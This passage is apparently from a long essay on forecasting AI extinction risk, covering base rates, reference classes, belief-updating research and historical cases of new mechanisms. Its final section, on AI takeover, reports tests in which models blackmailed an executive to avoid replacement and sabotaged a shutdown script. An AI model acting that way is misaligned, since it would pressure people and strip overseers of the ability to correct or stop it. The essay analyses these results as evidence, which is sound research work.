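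For a run of *m* further trials, the forecaster multiplies the fractions together: (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) × (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3) and so on, up to (*n* + *m*)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Everything cancels except the first numerator and the last denominator. The chance of getting through all *m* trials is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), and the chance of at least one event is

*m* / (*n* + *m* + 1).

Suppose two forecasters use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate the risk of catastrophe in the 74 years between 2026 and 2100. One starts from the roughly 300,000 years that humans have existed without going extinct and gets 74/300,075, or about 0.025%. The other starts from about 70 years of AI research without a catastrophe and gets 74/145, or about 51%. Both used a base rate, as tournament training recommends, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 2,000.

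The estimate also depends on what counts as a trial. Switching from years to months or decades makes little difference (the 51% estimate stays between 48% and 52%), but switching to a different kind of unit can change the answer completely. For example, we could treat each human life as a trial. About 100 billion people have been born so far, and about 10 billion more will be born by 2100.

| What counts as a trial | Trials so far | Trials to 2100 | Chance by 2100 |
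|---|---|---|---|
| A year of human existence | 300,000 | 74 | 0.025% |
| A human life | 100 billion | 10 billion | 9% |
| A year of AI research | 70 | 74 | 51% |

The middle row is related to the doomsday argument, which estimates how long humanity will last from our position in human history or among all the people who will ever live. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood...*, report that people have used one version to justify a chance of less than 2.5% that humanity will die out within 5,100 years, and another to justify a 20% chance that it will do so within a century.

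Risk estimates can differ widely even when some relevant data exist. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza experiments would start a pandemic. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control, but their results differed by more than seven orders of magnitude.

The superforecasters in the XPT gave a median estimate of 0.38% for extinction from AI. That is about fifteen times the estimate from counting years of human survival, so they can't have relied on that count alone.

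### What survivors can learn from surviving

A well-known objection to relying on the 300,000-year record is that people would see unbroken survival however dangerous the world had been, because if humans had gone extinct, nobody would be here to look. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that estimates of extinction risk based on such a record will be too low.

Their example is a supervolcanic eruption like that of Toba in Indonesia, which may have reduced the human population to about 1,000 people some 74,000 years ago. Suppose there is a 50% chance of such an eruption in a given period, and humans have a 10% chance of surviving one. Imagine 20 worlds like this. Ten have no eruption, and humans survive in only one of the ten that have one. That leaves 11 worlds with people, one of which has an eruption in its past. An eruption therefore appears in about 9% of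 the survivors' records, although the true chance was 50%, 5.5 times as high.

As eruptions become deadlier, this ratio grows without limit. For events that would certainly kill everyone, Ćirković and colleagues conclude that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates". They apply this to asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars, and to an old argument that particle colliders must be safe because the Earth has survived billions of years of more energetic cosmic-ray collisions.

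The main reply is *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), by the philosopher Teruji Thomas. He accepts that survivors of a dangerous world will tend to find few eruptions in their past, but points out that such a world is unlikely to have any survivors. Long survival is therefore evidence that eruptions are rare. He shows that this evidence exactly offsets the bias, so someone with a long enough record should believe that the true rate is close to the rate they observe.

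Suppose, for example, that people have lived through 11 periods and found one eruption in their past. They want to know whether their world is violent, with a 50% chance of an eruption per period, or calmer, with a 1 in 11 chance. In both worlds, 90% of eruptions are fatal.

- Humans have a 0.14% chance of lasting 11 periods in the violent world and a 39% chance in the calmer one, so survival favors the calmer world by about 280 to 1.
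- Among survivors, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as likely in the violent world as in the calmer one.
- Taken together, the evidence favors the calmer world by about 72 to 1.

The anthropic shadow argument gets the second step right but leaves out the first. A forecaster who ignored the issue and compared how likely each world was to produce one non-fatal eruption in 11 periods would also get 72 to 1.

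Thomas also imagines a Martian who faces no risk of extinction and studies the Earth's history. The Martian could have discovered a fatal eruption on Earth and an Earthling could not, but they have the same geological evidence, and it would be strange if they had to draw different conclusions from it. Thomas expects some philosophers to resist one step in his argument, about how to reason about chance events that affect how many observers there are. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, still thinks survivorship may lead people to underestimate natural catastrophes, and adds that we may live in a world where one is overdue and a small human action could set it off.

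Thomas's reply looks right, so the long record of human survival is good evidence about natural hazards. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) used the fact that humans have survived for at least 200,000 years to conclude that the yearly chance of extinction from natural causes is almost certainly below 1 in 14,000, and probably below 1 in 87,000. Over 74 years, those limits come to about 0.5% and 0.09%.

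But humanity's long record of survival is mostly a record of surviving natural hazards. AI was absent for all but the last 70 years of it, so the record is very weak evidence about whether people can survive AI. Ćirković and colleagues themselves note that deep history is generally a poor source of information about hazards that humans create.

### Disciplining the short record

If the long record is mostly irrelevant, a forecaster might turn to the 70 years of AI research. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to use that record to estimate when somebody would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defined as software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a human and at no greater cost. Developing AGI is a different event from a catastrophe, but many catastrophe scenarios require something like it, and it was also unprecedented when he wrote.

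If each of the 64 years since the field began in 1956 counts as a failed trial, Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance of AGI in the next 16 years, by 2036. Davidson thinks this is too high because in 1956 the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of work and a 91% chance within ten years. With months as trials, the ten-year figure would have been 99%. These chances are unreasonably high for such an ambitious research project.

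The rule also makes people overreact to failure. Suppose someone in 1956 thought there was a 20% chance that AGI was impossible, and used Laplace's rule for the other 80%. By 2020 they would have had to be 94% sure that it was impossible, just because nobody had built it in 64 years.

Davidson's solution is to let forecasters choose how hard the problem looked at the outset. If the first year of work had a 1 in *N* chance of success, and the forecaster otherwise updates as Laplace did, the chance of success in the next *m* years after *n* failures is

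*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. If *N* is 300 instead, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 20% to about 4%. The years of failure then matter much less, because they reduce the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364.

The estimate now depends on *N*, which Davidson chose using four reference classes. He thought the most relevant was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years, and adjusted for the bias from selecting successes. This class suggested a first-year chance between 1 in 3,000 and 1 in 50. The class of technologies that transformed work and society suggested a chance below 1 in 130. Famous mathematical conjectures each have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved per year. That class had the best data, but he considered it the least relevant.

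His remaining class was a check on the others. Scientists were trying to build perhaps ten transformative technologies in 2020, and a method that gave each a high yearly chance of success would predict implausibly many breakthroughs. A commenter on *Report on semi-informative priors for AI timelines* suggested technologies for this test, including mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality and highly accurate forecasts more than ten years ahead.

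Davidson chose a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, with a best guess of 1 in 300. He called the result a semi-informative prior, meaning a starting point that uses common sense and reference classes but ignores detailed evidence about AI. His central estimate for 2036 still depended on how he defined a trial. It was 4% if a trial was a calendar year, 8% if it was based on researchers' working time, and 15% if it was based on computing power. The last two were higher because he expected researchers and computing power to grow quickly. Weighting these approaches gave him 8% by 2036 (plausible range 1 to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (plausible range 5 to 35%).

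Davidson also ran into a version of the 300,000-year problem. People have always tried to automate their work, so one could start counting in 5000 BC, which would cut the estimate for 2036 to about 0.2%. Davidson thinks that is misleading, because technology changes much faster now than in ancient times. He suggests weighting each year by how much population, economic growth or technological progress it contained. The same correction makes sense for human survival, since a year in the Stone Age, when people made roughly the same tools as their grandparents had, provides little evidence about whether a new technology could destroy humanity.

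The semi-informative priors framework shows what somebody has to believe to reach a given answer, though the numbers are soft, as Davidson repeatedly says. To go below about 5% for 2036 from this kind of evidence, somebody had to believe that AGI had looked hundreds or thousands of years away from the very beginning, not just that nobody had built it yet. One reader of *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to the framework, was therefore too harsh in calling the method useless and objecting that it makes no sense to speak of a "first trial" for AGI.

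The framework would have fewer relevant cases to draw on for forecasting catastrophe. Davidson could look at how long scientific fields take to achieve their goals because many have done so. No technology has yet ended humanity, so a forecaster has to use less similar cases.

### Four reference classes for advanced AI

The obvious reference class for AI is **earlier technologies**. People have adopted many of them, including some that frightened the public, and learned to manage the harm. AI resembles them in important ways, since companies build and sell it, customers take time to adopt it and governments can regulate it. This is also the only one of the four classes with many well-documented cases.

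Laplace's rule gives different estimates depending on which technologies are counted. Someone who counts 100 major technologies and no extinctions gets about a 1% chance that the next one causes extinction, while someone who counts 1,000 gets 0.1%. A better objection is that almost none of these technologies could have killed everyone, so their safety record is little evidence about one that could. If the class includes only technologies that could conceivably have done it, such as nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens, there are perhaps two cases and the rule gives 25%. Even those two can't yet be counted as safe, because people still have both.

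One reference class is failed predictions of doom. Prophets and some scientists have announced the end of the world many times, and they have always been wrong. A forecaster who uses this class focuses on the people making the claim. Humans seem prone to apocalyptic thinking, so the forecaster should expect to hear frightening and convincing arguments whether or not the danger is real.

Nobody would survive to record a correct prediction of extinction, although on Thomas's argument the record is still some evidence. The larger difficulty is that the class mixes very different kinds of reasoning. A date worked out from scripture has little in common with an engineer's warning about a particular machine, and engineers' warnings are sometimes right. Discrediting a prediction also doesn't show that the risk is small. A forecaster who ignores every argument from people worried about AI is left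 with whatever probability they would have given without those arguments, which need not be close to zero.

The reference class of **more capable species displacing others** captures people's main worry about AI, that it might pursue its own goals and be better at achieving them than humans are. Unlike sewing machines, animals compete for resources, and many large mammals disappeared after humans reached their continents. The humans were mostly hungry or wanted the land, rather than hostile to the animals.

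Nearly all these extinctions involve the same newcomer, *Homo sapiens*, so dozens of lost species are closer to one observation than to dozens. Plenty of species also survived, and some, such as rats and pigeons, have thrived alongside humans. Evolution shaped humans to compete for food and territory, and the species that died out had no control over that process, whereas developers choose what to train AI systems to do and can test them before releasing them. The reference class also applies only if AI becomes both much more capable than people and independent of them, so at best it gives the chance of disaster once that has happened.

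One reference class is past transitions to much faster economic growth. Farming and industry each brought one, and each also transformed how people lived. The economist Robin Hanson has treated AI as a candidate for the next. The class is useful because it shows that the status quo has ended before, and that someone extrapolating from the preceding centuries would have missed the change.

But the class has only two clear cases. Davidson assumed two when he used transformative technologies to limit his estimate, and he conceded that the number of developments comparable to AGI might be zero. Neither of the two transitions wiped out humanity, although both went badly for many of the people living through them. The class is therefore much better evidence about how likely a transformation is than about whether anyone would survive it.

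These reference classes bear on different parts of the problem. Growth transitions are most relevant to whether AI will change the world quickly, competing species to what happens if AI systems become independent and more capable than people, and earlier technologies to how well societies deal with dangerous inventions. The record of failed prophecies is mostly a reason to check the arguments carefully. A forecaster can use each class for the step it fits, which is better than taking a probability of extinction directly from a single favorite. That still takes a lot of judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor would say that none of these classes is close enough to AI to help.

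Tournament research can't settle the choice, because the software that linked comparison classes to accuracy couldn't tell a good one from a bad one.

### What people mean by the outside view

People often describe this as a choice between the outside view and the inside view. In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2021) thinks "outside view" now covers so many different methods that people should stop using the phrase. Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, had earlier written a long summary of the superforecasting research and urged readers to use the outside view much more. He changed his mind after noticing what he and others were doing when they said they were using it.

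Originally, it meant using a reference class. By 2021, people were also using the phrase for:

- extrapolating a trend
- averaging the results of several methods
- adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias
- deferring to experts, markets or conventional wisdom
- distrusting a claim because it sounds like science fiction
- having a feeling that an event is unlikely, and calling that feeling a prior.

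He found that some people called one well-known model of AI timelines an outside view, while others called it an inside view. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class.

He complains that the other methods get undeserved credit. Tournament researchers found evidence for using comparison classes, and someone who then dismisses AI risk because it sounds weird can claim to be following that research. He also distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which may rest on one or two loosely similar cases. By that standard, competing species and growth transitions are analogies. One of his sample sentences for the word "analogy" is about whether to think of AI as a technology or as a new intelligent species.

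Kokotajlo thought the outside view works best when there are many past cases to count. He therefore thought it was "exactly backwards" to claim, as somebody had told him, that people can only understand AGI takeoff using the outside view because nobody has seen one.

A critical reviewer thought he went too far, arguing that people also misuse the word "truth" and nobody proposes giving it up. Another reader still found it helpful to distinguish between reasoning from patterns and reasoning about mechanisms, so long as nobody assumes that the first kind is scientifically proven.

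The reviewer is probably right that the words are worth keeping, but Kokotajlo is right about how people misuse them in arguments about AI. When someone says that the outside view favors a low risk, it helps to ask which cases they counted, so that other people can check those cases and propose better ones. Someone who can't name any cases is reporting an intuition, which the tournament evidence for comparison classes doesn't support.

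### No change, or more of the same change

People easily confuse extrapolating a trend with expecting the status quo to continue. Suppose the best AI score on a test is 60% and has been rising by one percentage point a month, and forecasters are asked whether it will pass 70%. If the question closes in three months, a forecaster who expects no change predicts a score of 60% and one who extends the trend predicts 63%, so both answer no. If it closes in two years, the first still predicts 60% and answers no, while the second predicts 84% and answers yes.

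In general, the two rules disagree when the question's threshold lies between today's level and the level the trend would reach by the deadline. A later deadline widens that gap, so short-term questions about slow-moving quantities give forecasters little practice in choosing between the rules, while questions about 2100 require them to choose. AI questions resolved since 2022 give some evidence about which rule does better.

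Even "no change" can mean several things. If the world economy grows by 3% a year, it will be about nine times its present size in 2100. A forecaster who expects the economy to stay the same size and one who expects its growth rate to stay the same can both say they expect the status quo to continue. A third, also extrapolating from the past, could expect growth to keep speeding up, as it has over the long run.

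Extinction has never happened, so the record is flat, and extending the trend gives the same forecast as expecting no change. The two rules give different forecasts for things that would make extinction more or less likely, such as how capable AI systems become and how much people rely on them.

A status-quo forecast can also be excellent for each year and poor for the century. If an event has the same chance *f* of happening every year, independently of the years before, its chance of happening at least once in *T* years is

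1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*.

An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 63% chance of happening at least once in a century. Somebody who predicts every January that it won't happen that year has a 99% chance of being right each time, but a forecast that it won't happen all century would probably be wrong.

The formula can also be reversed to convert a total risk by 2100 into a constant yearly risk. The yearly risks in this dispute are all small. A 20% risk by 2100 is equivalent to about 1 in 330 a year. The experts' 3% estimate for extinction in the XPT is equivalent to about 1 in 2,400 a year, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about 1 in 19,000.

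When the yearly risk is uncertain, applying the formula to its average overstates the long-run risk. Suppose a forecaster thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 2% or zero. The average is 1%, which would compound to 63% over a century, but the risk over the century is only 43% because there is a 50% chance that the yearly risk is zero. Laplace's rule already accounts for this uncertainty. After 70 safe years of AI research, it gives a chance of 1 in 72 for the next year, which would compound to 64% by 2100 if it stayed constant. The rule gives 51% because each further safe year would lower the estimate.

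The yearly risk may also change. Two forecasters could agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe this year is 1 in 10,000. One expects that risk to stay the same, which gives 0.7% over 74 years. The other expects it to grow by 5% a year as AI systems become more capable, which gives about 7%.

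## Small updates and distrust of new causal mechanisms

Forecasters start from a base rate and then decide how far to move when news arrives. Sometimes the news is a theory about how a disaster could happen in a way nobody has ever seen. Good tournament forecasters have a reputation for making small updates and for being wary of such theories. There are good data on the size of their updates, and they don't support moving less than the evidence warrants.

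### Small steps in the tournament data

The main study of how tournament forecasters change their minds is *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020). It covers 481 of the Good Judgment Project's questions and 515 people who worked alone and had revised their forecasts on at least ten questions. It measures how often each person revised a forecast, how many percentage points they moved on average, and how often they confirmed a forecast by re-entering their last number. Somebody who enters 25%, enters 25% again, moves to 45% and then drops to 9% has confirmed once and revised twice, by an average of 28 points.

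The researchers split each person's questions at random, measured updating habits on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this 50 times. The average person made two forecasts per question, 20 points apart. People who made bigger revisions had worse Brier scores (a correlation of .45), while those who revised more often had better ones (−.32). The correlation with revision size is stronger than any Karvetski and colleagues found between accuracy and a feature of written rationales.

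| Updating pattern | Average Brier score (0 to 2, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

Conservative updating, meaning moving less than the evidence warrants, was a mild fault even in the tournament that popularized small updates. Atanasov and colleagues rescaled every revision and rescored each person's last forecast. Shrinking the revisions made scores up to 4% worse, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% improved scores by 0.3%. About 65% of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, and 25% with smaller ones.

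Small updates were mostly a sign of a good first forecast, since a forecaster who starts out roughly right has little to change. Update size predicted the accuracy of first forecasts much better than that of last ones. Frequent updaters started out no more accurate than other forecasters but overtook them later, as they took in more news.

Training made people's revisions 12% smaller, and the researchers estimate that this accounted for 29% of its benefit, with a wide margin of error. The training taught people to begin from base rates, which probably gave them better starting points, but it never told them to make small revisions. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, accordingly recommend measures such as revision size more to organisers looking for good forecasters than to forecasters who want to improve. Even organisers should be careful with these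 measures on a question about 2100, because there is no outcome to show whether a person who barely moves from 0.1% started in the right place or is ignoring the evidence.

The mix of questions also matters. Where there was a clear status quo, it survived 77% of the time. On a question such as whether a president will fall by May, each quiet week should lower the forecast a little, so small steps score well when the answer turns out to be "no". Most questions were of this kind. On the rest, the link between step size and accuracy was only a third as strong, and the researchers couldn't distinguish it from zero, though they had only 165 forecasters. Their main text describes the link as significant in every such check, but their appendix contradicts this. They think the finding would hold in a tournament with more upheaval, and it might, but this evidence only weakly supports that view.

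The tournament studies also measured updates in percentage points. Going from 0.1% to 1% is a small update on that scale, although it multiplies the estimated risk by ten. A forecaster could therefore follow the tournament evidence by making only small updates and still greatly change their estimate of extinction risk.

### Ten doublings

Suppose a forecaster starts at 1% and receives ten independent pieces of evidence, each of which should double the odds. The odds start at 1 to 99 and end at 1,024 to 99, which is a probability of 91%. A conservative forecaster who moves the log odds only half as far each time multiplies the odds by 32 in total and ends at 24%.

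| Pieces of evidence | Full updating | Half updating |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 7.5% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 24% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 91% | 24% |

Both forecasters revise ten times, and both take small steps at first. After three pieces of evidence, the conservative one's expected Brier score is about 0.004 higher because of the error, on the 0-to-2 scale used above. After ten, it is 0.89 higher. This fault would hardly affect scores in a tournament whose questions close early or whose evidence rarely piles up in one direction.

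The calculation holds only if the ten pieces of evidence are independent. If they are ten newspaper articles about the same experiment, they amount to one doubling, and the right answer is 2%. If they come in five pairs that repeat each other, the conservative forecaster's 24% is right. Arguments about AI risk often circulate among people who have read the same essays and run similar tests on the same models, so working out how many independent pieces of evidence there are is at least as hard as judging how strong each one is.

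### Testing beliefs without knowing the answer

*Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) tests whether people change their minds too much without needing to know what they should believe. The test compares how much a person's probability, *p*, moves with how much their uncertainty falls. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in *p*. Uncertainty is *p*(1 − *p*), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. If the person updates correctly, movement should, on average, equal the fall in uncertainty.

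This is because today's probability must equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities. If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, the expected movement is the average of (*q* − *p*)², which equals the average of *q*² minus *p*². The expected fall in uncertainty is the same amount.

The probability of getting two heads in two coin tosses starts at 25%. If the first toss is heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, for a total movement (the sum of squared changes) of 5/16. If the first toss is tails, it drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. The average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty, 0.25 × 0.75.

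Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 3,408 Good Judgment Project forecasters and found that their forecasts moved 20% too much. Individual forecasters were fairly consistent in this. Among the more active ones, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at .71 with excess movement in the second. Prices on a sports betting exchange moved about 5% too much, and a baseball algorithm's predictions moved about 7% too little. Atanasov and colleagues ran a version of the test on their own sample and found that people who made small updates came close to the correct amount of movement, while those who made large updates far exceeded it.

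A person who puts the risk of AI extinction at 3% has an uncertainty, measured as variance, of 0.03 × 0.97, or about 0.029. They should expect the squared changes in their estimate to add up to that amount by the time the answer is known. Each move between 3% and 5% adds 0.0004, so someone who makes one such move a week will pass the expected lifetime total in under a year and a half.

But the test reveals little about one person's view of one risk. Augenblick and Rabin advise using it only on data with a total movement of at least 3, which would require about 100 separate 3% risks, each followed until it resolved. The test also becomes rather crude near zero, because the excess on each revision is (1 − 2*p*) times the change in *p*. For a small *p* that is almost the change itself, so the test mostly measures whether estimates have risen on average. If a thousand people all became more worried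 after seeing the same new model, their revisions would be closer to one observation than a thousand.

A predictable rise in worry isn't always a mistake. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Carlsmith (2023) discusses people who become more alarmed each time a better AI system comes out, although they had expected better systems. He thinks this is usually a sign that they hadn't taken their own expectations seriously, and says he has done it himself. But suppose, with invented numbers, that someone would put the risk at 5% if the next system is frighteningly capable and at 1% if it isn't, and thinks there is an 80% chance that it will be. Their estimate today should be 4.2%, and they should expect it to rise with 80% probability. The likely rise is 0.8 percentage points and the less likely fall is 3.2, so the expected change is zero.

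### Weak news and strong news

The tournament results seem to conflict. By one test, forecasters changed their estimates too much, but by another, they would have done better with larger changes. A possible explanation is that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*. A forecaster who did both would revise too much after minor news and too little after important news.

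In the main experiment, a computer picked one of two decks of cards at random and drew a card from it. The 500 participants knew what each deck contained and had to judge which one the card came from. The researchers varied how much the card revealed. When the card should have moved participants from 50% to less than about 64%, they tended to update too much, and they treated the weakest evidence as roughly twice as strong as it was. Above 64%, they updated too little.

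A simple formula fits the results. If *S* is the true strength of a piece of evidence, measured by how much it should change the logarithm of the odds, people act as if its strength were

0.88 × *S*^0.76.

This means that how far people update depends on how the evidence is divided. The ten doublings above should take someone from 1% to 91%. The formula predicts that the person would reach 89% if the doublings came one at a time, 32% if the same evidence came as a single discovery, and 99.9% if it came as a hundred tiny hints. The exact figures deserve little trust because they stretch the formula well beyond the experiment, which started people at 50% and used nothing as strong as that single discovery.

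The researchers then looked at betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the true strength of the news. They used the time left until the outcome as a stand-in for strength, because today's news usually reveals more about tomorrow's share prices than about prices in three months. Prices in both markets moved too much when the outcome was far off and generally too little as it approached. The 2025 journal version reports the same pattern in four settings. This tendency has exceptions. *Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* presents a model in which it can break down when people neglect several features of the evidence at once.

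A typical tournament question stays open for about three months. Most days bring weak news or none, and decisive news tends to arrive near the end. Forecasters can therefore do well by making small updates early on and a large one when the decisive news arrives.

For long-run AI questions, an even higher share of the news is probably weak. A new model's test scores may be strong evidence about next year's models, but in the study by Rosenberg and colleagues both camps already expected AI to outperform people at nearly all mental work by 2100. More progress is therefore only weak evidence about which camp is right about extinction, except insofar as it brings that date forward. Someone who raises their estimate of extinction risk with every product launch is probably overreacting. That the XPT's participants didn't converge isn't clear evidence of stubbornness, since arguments that both sides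 had already heard are weak news.

Tournament-trained forecasters are in danger of underreacting to the rare piece of strong evidence. In experiments on detecting sudden shifts, people underreacted most when the environment was unstable and the signals were clear, which is how people worried about AI would describe a real warning. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2022) reports that people react too little to information when inferring which hidden state they are in, but too much to the same information when revising forecasts of outcomes. If this carries over to AI, people will overreact to the latest benchmark score and be slow to conclude that AI development has become a runaway process.

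*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* predicts that the most useful people in this field will be "short-range belief updaters" whose judgments guide timely changes in policy, and that visionaries will be less useful. That seems sensible, provided the updaters are also willing to make a large update when they need to.

### Why new mechanisms deserve a discount

When the evidence for an event is an explanation of how it could happen, forecasters are usually right to discount it, because most such explanations turn out to be wrong. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials are never approved, although each had a causal explanation and promising laboratory results. Proposed mechanisms for ending the world have normally been tested far less than these drugs.

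Detail makes the problem worse. In 1982, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters at a conference about the following year. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations at 0.14% on average. Another group put the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would then suspend relations at 0.47%, although this can't be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Including the invasion as a reason more than tripled the estimate. Both estimates are in the range of probabilities at issue in the argument about AI extinction.

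But distrust of a mechanism doesn't determine how much to discount it and, as with doubts about the sceptics' method, a small chance that the mechanism is real can account for most of a low estimate. If a real mechanism would cause a catastrophe 40% of the time, a forecaster must be 99.75% sure that the mechanism isn't real to keep its contribution to the estimate to 0.1 percentage points.

### Rutherford and Szilard

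The standard warning against dismissing new mechanisms comes from September 1933. Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told an audience in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". The reference website Today in Science History takes this wording from *The Times*. The report annoyed the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, who read it in London and thought of a way to get that power. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each reaction could set off two more.

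Rutherford's remark was more reasonable than it sounds. He was talking about firing protons at atoms with an accelerator, which still uses far more energy than it releases because nearly all the protons miss. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* says he understood the nucleus's reserves of energy better than anyone and feared that people would release them before they had learned to live in peace. His mistake was to go from rejecting this method to nearly ruling out all others.

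Szilard knew of no element that would sustain a chain reaction. He tried several over the next five years, and none of them worked. In December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent on the chain reaction, to say there was no longer much point in keeping the patent. That same week, chemists in Berlin found that neutrons could split uranium.

So Szilard, who invented the mechanism, had gradually and sensibly lowered his own estimate, and then needed to raise it quickly. By his later account, Enrico Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility early in 1939 and, when asked what he meant, said ten per cent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it. By March, Szilard and others had detected the extra neutrons. The first reactor ran in December 1942.

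A forecast of 2% would have been defensible in 1933, but a forecaster who had raised it only to 3% by April 1939 would have updated too little.

### Alarms chosen by the same rule

One famous success shows very little, so a fair comparison needs a rule that also includes failures. The table lists processes that people might start and that would then sustain or copy themselves. In each case, someone with relevant training had raised the possibility before it had happened outside a laboratory. A dash means the warning came without a probability.

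| Process | Raised by | Odds given at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutron chain reaction | Szilard, 1933 | About 10% (Fermi, 1939) | Worked in 1942 |
| Fission bomb igniting fusion fuel | Fermi and Edward Teller, 1941 | Better than even within five years (US government advisers, 1949) | Worked in 1952 |
| Fission bomb igniting the atmosphere | Teller, 1942 | Close to zero, after calculation | Has not happened |
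| "Polywater" turning ordinary water into more of itself | F. J. Donahoe, 1969 | – | Polywater was contaminated water |
| Engineered microbes spreading from laboratories | Paul Berg and colleagues, 1974 | – | No known epidemic from that work |
| Programs copying themselves across networks | Fred Cohen, 1984 | – | The Morris worm, 1988 |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Eric Drexler, 1986 | 0.5% for extinction by 2100 from a nanotechnology accident (conference survey, 2008) | Nobody has built them |
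| Colliders making strange matter or black holes | Various, 1999 onwards | At most about 1 in 50 million (for strange matter) | No harm so far |

In three of the eight cases, the process did what its proponents said it would, though none of the three caused an extinction. That proportion is worthless as a base rate because these are only the cases people still talk about. The list leaves out warnings that came to nothing and never made the newspapers, and any that people acted on so early that nobody remembers the danger. The microbes may belong partly in that last group, because biologists paused the riskiest experiments and agreed on precautions before resuming them. The nanomachine estimate runs to 2100, so it can't be counted as a failure yet.

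This list is biased, but where specialists gave odds, they gave 10% and more than 50% to the processes that worked, and half a per cent or much less to the others. Somebody who applied the same discount to every unfamiliar mechanism would have ignored this difference. However, there are too few cases to prove anything, and Fermi's figure comes from a man who had every reason to remember it.

In the 2008 survey, taken at a conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risks, the median respondent gave a 5% chance that superintelligent AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the same 5% to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology. AI has since advanced enormously, while molecular nanotechnology has hardly progressed. This is awkward for people worried about AI, because people who took unfamiliar mechanisms seriously couldn't tell in advance which of these two technologies would develop.

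Nobody seems to have compiled a systematic sample of warnings about new dangers. Researchers could do so by choosing a source in advance, such as every letter to a scientific journal over some decades that gave such a warning, and recording the odds that people gave before the outcome was known. Reviewers who didn't know the outcomes could then score how well supported each mechanism had been. Until somebody does that, any claim about whether distrusting new mechanisms helps over the long run rests on examples.

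### What good mechanisms had going for them

The cases suggest that the most useful sign of a credible new mechanism is that its parts work separately. By spring 1939, physicists had seen uranium split and had counted the neutrons that came out. They still had to arrange the uranium so that enough neutrons hit another nucleus, but this was an engineering problem with known ingredients. Before anyone saw a virus spread across the internet, Cohen had shown in experiments that one could take over a computer system in under an hour. Drexler's nanomachines, by contrast, had detailed designs but no working parts.

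Independent checks by people who would be happy to find a mistake are also valuable. A French team measured the extra neutrons at almost the same time as Szilard's group in New York. For the burning atmosphere, Hans Bethe and others calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. Checks can mislead, though. Many laboratories reproduced polywater because their glassware was dirty, and scientists abandoned the idea only after chemists analysed the impurities. In 1954, leading physicists expected Castle Bravo, an American hydrogen bomb test, to yield about six megatons, but it yielded fifteen because they had overlooked a reaction in one of the forms of lithium in the fuel.

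The remaining sign, early partial effects, is the easiest to misread. Whether a chain reaction sustains itself depends on *k*, the average number of new reactions that each one causes. If *k* is 0.9, a single reaction leads to about ten in all before the chain dies out. If *k* is slightly above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. An experimental pile in 1941 reached about 0.87, which looked like failure to anyone waiting for a chain reaction but showed the physicists how far they had to go. Mechanisms with a threshold like this may give only faint warnings, which are most useful to people who know where the threshold is.

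### AI takeover by the same standards

An AI takeover would require several steps, and one of them, building very capable systems, is well advanced. Two others have partly occurred: systems pursuing aims that nobody intended and systems resisting correction.

In 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, tested 16 models from several developers in simulated offices. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed the executive in most trials. That year Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, reported that some models sabotaged a shutdown script so they could finish a set of maths problems.

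How far these results should move a forecaster depends on how likely they would have been if takeover were impossible. Anthropic's researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and a system trained on human writing might well follow the story the scenario suggested. If such a result had a 90% chance of appearing in a world where takeover is a real danger and a 60% chance in a world where it isn't (again, invented numbers), a forecaster should multiply the odds by 1.5, which moves a 1% estimate to about 1.5%. Ten variations on the same scenario would add much less than ten times that evidence.

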